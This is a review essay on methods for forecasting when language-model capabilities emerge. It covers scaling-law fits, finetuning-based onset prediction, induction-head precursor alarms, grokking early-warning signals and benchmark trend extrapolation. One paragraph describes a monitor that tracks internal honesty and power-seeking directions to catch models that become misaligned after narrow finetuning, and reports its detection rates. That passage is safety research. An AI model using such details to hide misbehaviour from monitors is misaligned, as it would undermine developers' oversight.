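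Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both improved markedly only after the loss passed the same threshold. The Brier score had been improving slowly before then, but the models weren't necessarily learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is much better, although neither model has any information about which option is correct.

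*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found emergence on MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a continuous metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including vocabulary and word length. Zhao and colleagues found that their runs still fell into two groups under a continuous score. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

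These findings are compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that the loss on correct answers improves while accuracy is flat. A model can learn what an answer to an exam question looks like, which raises the probability of all four options, well before it can tell which option is right. Learning what answers look like is easy to measure in weak models, but forecasters have to check for each task whether it helps predict when a model will pick the right one.

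### Counting rare successes

When a task has no multiple-choice options and guessing almost never works, forecasters can keep the harsh metric and measure it more finely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast of this type, for HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged these over a group of problems, and fitted:

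−(mean log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm gives more weight to progress on hard problems. Improving from one success in 1,000 attempts to two changes the average as much as improving from 10% to 20%, though it would barely change an average taken without the logarithm.

OpenAI fitted its forecasts to the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It recorded the forecasts before GPT-4's training ended, using only information available before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. GPT-4's result on the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI graphed, was very close to the forecast. OpenAI reports that its forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

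A thousandfold extrapolation is impressive, and no forecast of onset has extrapolated nearly as far. But the method only works on problems that every model in the fit can solve at least once, given enough attempts. The 15 excluded problems were the ones most likely to have a real onset, meaning a first success, between the small models and GPT-4. So OpenAI showed that it could forecast how an existing ability would improve. The forecast's miss on the easiest group of problems is a little worrying, since small models' pass rates should be easiest to measure there.

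The mean log pass rate is also less informative than it looks, because models with the same value can have very different average pass rates. A model that solves each of two problems 10% of the time has the same mean log pass rate as one that always solves the first and solves the second 1% of the time, but their average pass rates are 10% and about 50%. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a bet was wise given the odds, its earlier models had got worse with size, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

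#### Sampling until a model succeeds

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method in more detail. Its procedure, PassUntil, samples answers to a problem until one or two pass, up to about 100,000 attempts. Dividing passes by attempts gives an estimate of the pass rate, which can be as low as one in 100,000.

Their scaling law follows from the same reasoning as p^L. If the loss on every token of the answer shrinks towards zero as a power of model size N, multiplying the token probabilities gives:

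pass rate ≈ exp(−c·N^(−α))

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line: log(−log(pass rate)) = log c − α·log N. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters passes 0.01% of the time, and one with a billion passes 1% of the time. The law then predicts 10% at 10 billion parameters and 32% at 100 billion. An ordinary test with 100 questions and one attempt at each would probably have recorded no passes for the smallest model.

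Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data and used those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the pass rates of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They fitted the law once to the average pass rate and once to each problem separately. In the per-problem version, they used the loss on the reference answers to help with problems that the small models rarely solved.

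| Test | Actual pass rate | Forecast from separate problems | Relative error | Forecast from the average | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 5.99% | 0.05% | 6.55% | 9% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 4.40% | 3% | 5.19% | 21% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.352% | 2% | 0.377% | 9% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% | 0.238% | 9% |

The abstract gives only the smallest of the four errors, 0.05%. The others are still good for pass rates this low, and one of the tests, Emoji Movie, was a standard example of emergence. It asks the model to name a film from a string of emojis. But the larger model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model used to fit the law. It also solved no more than 6% of the problems on any test, so the experiment didn't show whether the law would still hold at the thresholds people usually care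 about.

Hu and colleagues also found tasks that did not follow the law. They tried eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, performance rose faster and faster relative to the straight line. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few data points to tell whether the law held.

The need for several correct steps in a row can't explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the law, the hardest step increasingly limits success on the whole task, and growth slows relative to the line. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and that the best one determines its success. A mechanism that is useless in small models but improves quickly could then overtake the one the forecaster has been measuring. They tested this idea only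 by fitting a curve with two mechanisms, so it remains a guess. If it is right, a forecaster can miss a jump even with very precise measurements of small models.

PassUntil also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing is right a quarter of the time and hides any small improvement.

### Using many models and benchmarks

Most developers train only a few sizes of each model, so a scaling curve for one family may have three to five points. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got round this by pooling about 100 publicly available models. Model families differ in how much ability they gain from the same compute, so plotting all of them against compute gives a messy picture. The researchers instead described each model m by a short list of capability scores, S(m), and assumed three relationships:

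1. Ordinary benchmarks: B(i, m) ≈ γᵢ·S(m)
2. Compute: S(m) ≈ θ_f·log C(m) + ν_f
3. The task to be forecast: log(E(m) / (1 − E(m))) ≈ β·S(m) + α

In the first equation, B(i, m) is the model's error on benchmark i, and γᵢ holds the weights that link the benchmark to the capability scores. In the second, C(m) is training compute, and θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently family f turns compute into capability. In the third, E(m) is the model's error on the target task. Under this equation, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. Because β and α don't depend on the family, a single curve covers all the models.

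The capability scores come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the few combinations of variables that account for most of the variation in a dataset. Across 77 models from 21 families, three components explained about 97% of the variation in common benchmark scores, and the first alone explained nearly 80%. The first component is close to an overall average, the second mainly reflects mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

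A forecaster calculates these scores for the weaker models, fits the third equation to their results on the target task, and uses it to predict the results of stronger models. The forecaster can also use the second equation to express the prediction as the compute that a reference family of models would need. Ruan and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2.

For their main test, the researchers fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, about 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs, and used it to predict the performance of 30 larger models. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions were accurate, and far better than those based on compute alone. Many of the 47 models were already nearly perfect on the two arithmetic tasks, which would have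 made the test trivial, so the researchers lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks. They also forecast GPT-4's performance as an agent from much weaker models, and registered their curves in advance so that they could be checked later against new models.

The method has an advantage over forecasting from a single model family because it uses many models, some of which are likely to be just starting to score above chance. It also depends on having such models. Ruan and colleagues describe forecasting the transition using models "only slightly above random", and if every model is at chance, the data cannot determine β and α.

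Forecasts made when scores have just begun to rise are also fragile. Suppose one model scores 1% and a second, with ten times the compute, scores 4%. On an S-shaped curve of this type, accuracy reaches 50% at about 175 times the second model's compute. If the second model's true score is 3%, reaching 50% takes nearly 1,300 times its compute. Using more models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

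A new capability also might not depend on the same three components. They summarise what common benchmarks measure, so forecasts based on them could miss a capability that depends on something else.

### Proxy tasks

Proxy tasks apply the same idea to early training. A proxy task is one on which weak models already make visible progress, and performance on it tends to correlate with the capability of interest. *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) proposed this approach, with the use of external tools as an example. *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests it more thoroughly.

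They began with 42 benchmarks and weighted each by two numbers, alignment and consistency. Alignment is the correlation, across 34 existing models, between scores on the benchmark and scores on a test of tool use. Consistency measures whether scores on the benchmark reflect real differences in training. To calculate it, they trained five small models on different datasets and three on different samples from a single dataset, then divided the variance of the first group's scores by that of the second. The ratio was 57 for C3, a Chinese reading test, but only 0.9 for a Chinese test of logical inference, where random variation affected scores about as much as the data did. The forecast for a model is the weighted sum of its scores on the chosen benchmarks.

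Reasoning and problem-solving tests aligned most closely with the target skill. But coding and mathematics tests such as HumanEval and GSM8K were too unstable early in training to be useful, and the final proxies came from six reading, inference and knowledge tests. The best proxies for a skill may therefore be emergent too.

The main experiment compared six training set-ups, which combined two learning-rate schedules with three ways of filtering the data, at both 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers used proxy scores at four points in pretraining to predict how the set-ups would rank on tool use after further training on examples of it. At the first two points, the forecasts got three to five of the 15 pairs of set-ups wrong, while guessing would get seven or eight wrong on average. Three pairs were bound to be ties at those points because the two schedules hadn't yet diverged.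 At the last point, the forecasts got zero to two pairs wrong, while a ranking by loss got six to ten wrong.

This method could help a developer choose between training set-ups, because it predicts which of several models will be better at using tools. But it doesn't predict the training step or scale at which any of them will start to succeed. Its best results also come from the end of pretraining, when little remains to be forecast except the effect of the last round of training.

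### Finetuning as an early test

Snell and colleagues have a method for forecasting onset that can work even when every available model is still at chance. It relies on finetuning, which means training an existing model a little further on examples of one task. They found that finetuned models begin to succeed at a higher pretraining loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), and that finetuning on more examples makes the onset come earlier in pretraining. A forecaster can therefore finetune weak models on different numbers of examples, observe how the onset shifts, and extrapolate to where it would be with almost no examples.

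They measured scale by pretraining loss, L, and described performance with two straight lines:

performance = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

While the loss is above E, performance stays at the floor, B. Below E, it rises along a line with slope A. E is the onset, and the forecaster's task is to estimate it for few-shot prompting. Snell and colleagues found that E depends on the number of finetuning examples, D, roughly as follows:

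E(D) = k·log(D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are constants. The researchers fitted both equations together to all the finetuning results, giving more weight to the smallest sets of examples. They then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, often five or six.

With invented values of k = 0.005, α = 2 and C = 1.80, onset comes at a loss of 2.16 after finetuning on 5,000 examples, 1.99 after finetuning on 500, and 1.81 with five examples in a prompt. If the best available model has a loss of 1.95, it will succeed after finetuning on 500 examples but fail with the prompt. The forecaster can observe the first two onsets but has to extrapolate to the third.

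#### Results on four benchmarks

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models with versions saved at many points in training. They fitted the law to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model. None of these had passed the onset on any of four benchmarks, except for three that had only just passed it on GSM8K and still scored below 3%. They took the true onsets from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which did pass them. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true onset. They then removed the most advanced 3-billion-parameter versions one by one to see how early the method still worked. The lead in the table is the compute of the first model past the onset, divided by that of the strongest model in the earliest successful fit.

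| Benchmark | Predicted loss at onset | Actual loss at onset | Error (nats) | Lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

This is the strongest evidence that models at chance can reveal where an onset lies. It directly answers the sceptics' claim that flat scores leave nothing to extrapolate, since finetuning brings part of the climb into view. (The choice of benchmarks and test data has some flaws.)

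The leads are short, though. Google's PaLM scored above chance on Word in Context after GPT-3 had failed, but it used about eight times GPT-3's compute, so even a fourfold lead would have been too small to forecast that success from GPT-3. The 3.9-fold lead on GSM8K also depends on counting from the earliest successful forecast. A fit with slightly more data missed by 0.110 nats, just outside the limit for success, and Snell and colleagues attribute that miss to noise.

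The fits were also unstable. When Snell and colleagues repeated them with some of the model versions or finetuning sets left out, more than a third missed the onset by over 0.1 nats. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out just the last model version raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The 90% interval for that error ran from 0.86 to 1.80, so even its low end was far from the true onset. Even with all the data, the 90% intervals for MMLU and CoLA didn't contain the true onset.

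Nobody fully understands why finetuning shifts the onset. Two methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged had almost no effect: changing the number of examples in the prompt, and prefix tuning, which trains a short input to the model. Updating the parameters did shift the onset, even with LoRA, which restricts the update to a very simple form. Finetuning may speed up a change that pretraining would have produced later, or it may draw out an ability the model already has. In the second case, a developer worried about misuse might care more about the onset after finetuning, because anyone who can finetune the model can draw out the ability.

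#### The APPS forecast

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for a task that no model in the family could yet do. APPS is a set of difficult programming problems, and the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them on the first try. After finetuning the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models on different amounts of APPS data, they predicted that models would begin to solve the problems with few-shot prompting at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the largest model.

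To turn this into a model size, they read the losses of four Llama 2 models off a published graph and fitted a scaling law to them.

| Llama 2 model | Pretraining loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1.75 |
| 13 billion | 1.675 |
| 34 billion | 1.575 |
| 70 billion | 1.5 |

Under this law, the predicted onset corresponds to about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval from roughly 250 to 500 billion. A second way of estimating the uncertainty gave a range of 225 to 830 billion.

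The four losses also show how lenient the 0.1-nat criterion is. The 13- and 34-billion-parameter models are exactly 0.1 nats apart, and one is 2.6 times the size of the other. At larger sizes, the same difference in loss corresponds to a larger ratio in size, because each further reduction in loss takes more parameters. Refitting the scaling law to the same losses puts the point 0.1 nats before the predicted onset at about 105 billion parameters and the point 0.1 nats after it at about 1.1 trillion, so Snell and colleagues would count the forecast as a success if onset came anywhere in a tenfold range. The range in compute is also about tenfold, because all the models trained on the same amount of text. A developer deciding whether the next model needs extra safety tests would need quite different plans for the two ends of that range.

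The errors on the four benchmarks were smaller than 0.1 nats, so the error in the APPS forecast may be too. The forecast is hard to check because it applies only to a larger model trained on Llama 2's data, which was reportedly not chosen with code in mind. If a developer added more code to the data, the capability could appear earlier without proving the forecast wrong.

The method may be better suited to comparing datasets. Snell and colleagues applied it to two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different text, measuring the loss of both on the same validation set. The method correctly predicted that the second version would reach onset on MMLU at a higher loss, with errors of 0.03 and 0.01 nats. They warn that the law may not hold for models with a different architecture or models trained to imitate other models. Finetuning may also reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills.

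### Learning the shape of the curve

More recent work drops the assumption that one equation fits every task. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast the accuracy of language models from the results of other training runs. It learned from 144 runs covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, with scores on 66 tasks. It takes as input a model's accuracy so far and the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Two models with the same average loss can differ in which tokens they predict well, and NeuNeu can use that difference.

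On new runs, NeuNeu's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. S-shaped curves fitted to the loss were off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss. About 78% of outcomes fell inside NeuNeu's 80% intervals, so the intervals were close to the right width. NeuNeu also did better than the curves on unfamiliar model families, including one that is not a pure transformer.

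These averages are weak evidence of how well a method predicts onset. If scores on a task stay at chance for most of a run, most of the run is easy to forecast, and a late jump adds only a few large errors. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from the training runs gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for NeuNeu. A version of NeuNeu given only past accuracy, without token probabilities, had an error of 2.1. The token probabilities therefore added very little on MMLU, the benchmark where emergence is best documented. NeuNeu also needs results from the first 20% of the run it is forecasting, so a developer can use it only after training has begun.

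## The case for forecasting within a training run

Finetuning, proxy tasks and NeuNeu all rely on a model's outputs. Other researchers look at the model's internal components instead. A capability often depends on several components, some of which form before others. If researchers know which component forms first, they can watch for it during training and forecast the capability before the model can do the task. So far they have mostly tried this on very small models and simple skills, and the skill they understand best is continuing a repeated pattern.

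### Induction heads and their precursor

Given the text "a b c a b", a model should predict "c". Language models learn to do this with a circuit made of two kinds of attention head. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes how it works:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head links each token to the one before it. The model's internal record of "c" now includes the fact that "b" came just before.
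2. In a later layer, an induction head matches the final "b" with the position marked "preceded by b". That position holds "c", so the head raises the probability of "c" as the next token.

The circuit works whatever the tokens mean, so it can continue a list of names or a string of random numbers.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, for example, they got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

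The previous-token head is the precursor, and there is good evidence that it helps to produce the capability. Olsson and colleagues changed some models so that every head had direct access to the preceding token, which made a previous-token head unnecessary. Models with two or more layers then learned sooner to use earlier text, and one-layer models, which normally never learn to do this, also learned it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports the effect of removing eight or nine previous-token heads from trained models. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, accuracy on a copying test fell from 4% to zero, while removing random heads did not lower it. The result for a third model, OLMoE, is less clear, because removing random heads also destroyed most of its copying ability.

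A skill may appear suddenly even if its parts form earlier. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied small two-layer models that learned to label images from examples in the prompt. By holding some of the internal activity fixed throughout training, they identified three parts of the circuit behind this skill that each develop smoothly. They suggest that the jump comes from the interaction between these parts. If the circuit works only when all three parts do, performance can jump for the same reason as exact-match scores, which stay low until a model gets nearly every token right. A forecaster who can measure one of the parts may therefore see progress before it shows in the model's behaviour.

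### A formula based on training settings

It's possible to forecast the onset of induction heads without looking inside the model at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends mainly on two settings that developers choose before training:

onset step ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the batch size, the number of passages the model sees at each step, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. Doubling the batch size brings onset forward by about 23%, and doubling the passage length by about 35%. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

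Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 35 models and report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and actual onsets, measured in tokens. This correlation overstates the formula's accuracy because the number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by B and C, so B and C appear on both sides of the comparison. Cross-validation is a fairer test. The researchers fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the onsets for the other seven. Across five different splits, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. However, they gave no intervals for individual onsets and did not register predictions for future runs.

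A developer can use the formula before training starts, which gives it the longest possible lead time. But it predicts the same onset step for every seed of a configuration. When Aoyama and colleagues trained six configurations with three seeds each, the standard deviation of the onset step ranged from about 2% to 16%. They also left out the models with the shortest passages, which never formed induction heads. With passages of eight tokens and a batch size of 16, the formula predicts onset at about step 57,000, but the model trained for millions of steps without forming induction heads.

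### Early warnings of grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for thousands of steps, and then suddenly starts getting them right. Its accuracy on the training examples is close to 100% throughout the delay, so it can't be used to predict the change. Several papers from 2026 propose predicting it from signals inside the network.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measures how far apart a network's representations of different answers are, relative to the spread among examples with the same answer, and raises a flag when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. On a multiplication task, the flag came before grokking with all eight seeds, by 950 steps on average.

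Golwala didn't use the flag to forecast when grokking would happen, but the published results allow a rough check of how well that would have worked. Predicting grokking 950 steps after each flag would have missed by about 210 steps on average, compared with 350 for predicting the average grokking step every time. Both rules use averages from the runs they are predicting, so they would probably do worse on new runs. The flag still gives some information about timing, but how far it came before grokking depended on the amount of training data. When the network trained on half of all possible examples, the flag came at the same time as grokking, and at 40% it came 500 steps after grokking.

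In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) measured how much a model's parameters differ when it trains on the same two batches in opposite orders. This difference rose sharply before grokking in at least 25 of the 27 runs that grokked, across two tasks. Xu also fitted a law relating the lead time to the grokking step, which explained 99% of the variation on one task.

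That number is less impressive than it sounds, because the lead time is the grokking step minus the step at which the signal rose. If the signal usually rises very early, the lead time and the grokking step are almost the same. The law also takes the grokking step as its input, which a forecaster doesn't know. In three runs that differed only in their seeds, the signal rose at step 200, but grokking followed at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu did not score any dated forecasts, and these three runs suggest that such forecasts would have been poor.

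*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a scored forecast. Spectral entropy is high when a network's internal activity is spread evenly over many directions, and low when it is concentrated in a few. The researchers fitted a curve that converts the entropy into the number of steps left before grokking. They fitted it on nine seeds, predicted the tenth, and repeated this for each seed.

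The average error was 3.2%, but only for forecasts made just before grokking. Truong and colleagues measured the entropy every 200 steps, and grokking came at step 14,360 on average. A forecaster who predicted immediate grokking at the last measurement would have been off by about 1.4%. For an individual run, they recommend a 95% interval of about 6,000 steps either way, which is realistic but too wide to be much use. The entropy also fell in a simpler type of network that never grokked.

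### Thirty runs that differ only in their seeds

Howe set out to issue a dated forecast with an interval for each run and to measure how much warning it gave, which these papers mostly had not done. The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language. Passages in this language contain repeated stretches at varying distances, so a model can't learn to copy just by looking back a fixed number of tokens. The runs differed only in their seed, so the formula from Aoyama and colleagues would give all 30 the same date.

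Onset came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the slowest run took 1.31 times as long as the fastest. Howe had decided in advance that the experiment needed a ratio of at least 1.3. The runs barely met that minimum, so there wasn't much variation to predict.

The alarm goes off when a head in the first layer gives the preceding token at least 10% of its attention on average. Howe compared the order in which the alarms went off with the order in which the models learned to copy. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.977, with a 95% interval from 0.911 to 0.995. The alarm went off a median of 975 steps before onset, about 15% of the training up to that point.

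The alarm based on training loss had the same rank correlation, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, even though Howe chose the most favorable threshold with hindsight. In at least one run it went off 25 steps after onset.

A high correlation is therefore not enough to show that an alarm forecasts the onset. An alarm that went off exactly ten steps after every onset would rank the runs perfectly and have a correlation of 1, but it would forecast nothing. A rule can score well on correlation just by detecting the event as it happens. The loss alarm comes close to this, because it responds to the fall in loss that occurs when the model starts to copy. Howe originally planned to compare the two alarms by correlation alone. On that measure the precursor alarm did no better than the loss alarm, which Howe reports as a failed prediction.

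The models also began to copy slightly better before the main jump, but this early improvement had a correlation of only −0.03 with the time of onset. Unlike the internal measurement, it did not help predict when the jump would come.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests another monitor, on models that start to misbehave generally after finetuning on something narrow, such as harmful medical advice. The monitor tracks internal directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. It missed only 1.8% of the dangerous saved versions of the models and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it went off at or before the point where misbehaviour passed the researchers' threshold. But an alarm at that point gives no advance warning, so this count doesn't show whether the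 monitor can forecast misbehaviour or only detect it. Detection alone could still save a developer a lot of expensive testing.

### The blind tests

Howe then tested the rule, which predicts onset 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, on new configurations without changing it further. Each test used ten new runs, which Howe scored once.

| Test | What changed | Onsets inside the interval | Median lead time |
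|---|---|---|---|
| First | A wider model and less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 1,012 steps |
| Second | A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 987.5 steps |

Howe had expected the offset to be the weak point, since thresholds fitted to one kind of grokking run had failed on another. But the median gap between alarm and onset hardly changed, and ten runs per test would have been enough to reveal a badly wrong offset.

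### Why the fixed gap failed

The gap was stable only because neither test had much effect on how long the models took to learn. Howe then varied the training settings to find out what determines the gap. If the gap were a fixed amount of text, halving the batch size would double the number of steps in the gap, and changing the learning rate would have no effect. If it were a fixed amount of movement in the parameters, which is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, halving the learning rate would double the number of steps, and the batch size wouldn't matter much.

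Neither explanation worked. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and onset 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Onset would then typically come 2,200 or 2,300 steps after the alarm, more than 1,000 steps after the interval ended.

Howe looked back over 80 runs and found that the gap between alarm and onset was roughly a constant fraction of the time to onset. The alarm typically went off 84.3% of the way to onset. In half of the runs it went off between 82.5% and 86.5% of the way, and the full range was 73.9% to 89.8%. (For runs in a language built to trigger false alarms, Howe used a different alarm, which combined the precursor with a measure of behaviour.) The new rule is that onset comes at about 1.19 times the alarm step, which is 1 divided by 0.843. For the interval, Howe used 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, roughly the full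 range among the 80 runs.

Finding a pattern in 80 completed runs is much easier than predicting new ones, so Howe froze this rule as well, then trained five models at a learning rate not used in any earlier run. All five onsets fell inside the interval, at 1.160 to 1.226 times the alarm step.

Suppose the alarm goes off at step 5,500, which would be typical of the original 30 runs. The fixed rule adds 825 and 1,125 to the alarm step, and the proportional rule multiplies it by 1.11 and 1.36. The table also shows an alarm at step 12,000, which might happen if training were about half as fast.

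| Rule | Alarm at step 5,500 | Alarm at step 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: interval | 6,325 to 6,625 | 12,825 to 13,125 |
| Fixed: best estimate | 6,475 | 12,975 |
| Proportional: interval | 6,105 to 7,480 | 13,320 to 16,320 |
| Proportional: best estimate | 6,545 | 14,280 |

The best estimates for the first alarm are only 70 steps apart, but the two intervals for the second alarm don't overlap. The evidence from slower training favours the proportional one.

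The proportional rule works in more settings than the fixed rule but is much less precise. Its interval for the first alarm is 1,375 steps wide, compared with 300 for the fixed rule. The onsets in all 30 original runs fell within 1,750 steps of each other, so an interval this wide barely separates early seeds from late ones. In the last blind test, an interval of 1.15 to 1.23 times the alarm step would have been a third as wide and still contained all five onsets, but nobody could have known that in advance. Howe advises developers to measure the multiples on their own runs, which could give more precise intervals but requires training the same model many times.

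Nobody knows why the fraction is about 84%, or whether it would be the same for other capabilities. If it were, the alarm for a capability that appeared on day 60 of a training run would go off around day 51. Nine days would be enough to prepare extra tests or pause the run.

### Evidence from public models

Howe's models were tiny. To see whether the precursor also comes first in ordinary language models, Howe checked saved versions from five sets of Pythia models and from two generations of OLMo, another openly available family. Onset was again defined as a 2-nat advantage on repeated text.

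| Model family | Last saved version before onset | Attention to the preceding token | Advantage on repeated text | First version after onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion tokens | 0.37 | 0.02 nats | 2.1 billion tokens |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion |

In all three families, the precursor was well above the alarm threshold of 0.10 while copying was still weak or absent. Howe had fixed both thresholds before examining the OLMo models. This is good evidence that the order of events isn't limited to small models trained on artificial languages. But we can infer very little from it about the length of the warning, because onset in OLMo-2 could have come at any point in a stretch of 20 billion tokens.

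The OLMo results also raise doubts about the formula based on training settings. Aoyama and colleagues thought that even the earliest saved version of OLMo, at 4 billion tokens, probably came after onset, and their formula puts onset at about 1.3 billion tokens for passages of 2,048 tokens. Howe found copying still below the threshold at 8 billion. Part of the difference arises because Aoyama and colleagues date onset from the start of the rise in induction, while Howe dates it from strong copying. The formula also has no term for the learning rate. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for every model they trained themselves, but Howe's experiments suggest that changing it can shift onset considerably.

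Public models can't show whether the precursor predicts which seeds will lead to early copying. Howe attributes this to there being only one public run per configuration. The five sets of Pythia models also share a batch size and passage length, and copying appeared between the same two saved versions in all of them.

However, van der Wal and colleagues have released ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes. The saved versions of those runs jump from step 512 to step 1,000, though, and induction heads seem to form in between. Step 1,000 is nearly twice as far into training as step 512, whereas Howe's slowest run took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest, so ten seeds could differ by that much and still all have their onset inside the gap. Skills that appear later may be easier to study. Baherwani and colleagues saw onset vary between seeds when they asked these same models to continue a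 sequence of numbers.

Saved versions of a model also show that a capability can fade after onset. One Pythia model with 70 million parameters had an induction score of 0.93 soon after onset, but the score had fallen to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. For that model, a forecast could predict the first onset exactly and still give the wrong idea of what the finished version can do.

### Capabilities without a known precursor

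Forecasting this way depends on knowing which component to watch. Researchers identified the induction circuit by analyzing the internals of small models that already had it, and they can't do that for a capability no model has yet. Once one model has gained a capability, a developer might find a precursor in it and use that to forecast when the next model will gain the same capability, but this wouldn't help forecast when the first model will gain it.

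Even copying is more complicated than the two-step description suggests. Singh and colleagues found three previous-token heads in one small model, feeding several induction heads in overlapping combinations. When they left only one second-layer head working, the model still learned the task, but when the ability appeared depended on which head they kept. A skill such as finding security flaws in software probably involves many more components and combinations. One model might gain the skill without the component that came first in another. Howe accepts that most of the capabilities people worry about have no known precursor.

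## The case for dated trends and expert judgement

Forecasters who predict calendar dates rely on the regularity of progress at the frontier, meaning the best models available at a given time. If the best score on a benchmark has been rising along a smooth curve, they extend the curve to estimate when it will cross a threshold. If there is no curve to extend, they ask people who know the field. Neither method requires a precursor or an account of how the capability arises.

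Randomness between training runs matters less for this kind of forecast. Suppose five companies each train a model, and each model has an independent 60% chance of gaining some capability. There is then a 99% chance that at least one model will gain it. In practice the chances aren't independent, because companies use similar methods and an obstacle that stops one may stop them all. Still, it should be easier to predict when some company's model will pass a test than whether a particular model will.

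### From release date to benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues compared six versions of this approach. Each starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two of them fit an S-shaped curve directly from that starting point to the benchmark score. The other four go through a measure of general ability:

1. z = c·x + d
2. y = σ(e·z + f)

Here x is the release date or the logarithm of compute, z is general ability, and y is the benchmark score. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, and c, d, e and f are constants that the researchers estimate from the data.

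They fitted the first equation only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or, for compute, no smaller model) had beaten. They fitted the second to every model because they expected weak and strong models to follow the same relationship between ability and score. The second equation therefore has many more data points than a curve fitted only to frontier models.

They tried two measures of ability. One was the rating based on users' votes, which comes from the website Chatbot Arena. The other was the first principal component of benchmark scores, the near-average that Ruan and colleagues had used. The backtest on 38 models gave these typical errors, in percentage points:

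| Measure of general ability | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

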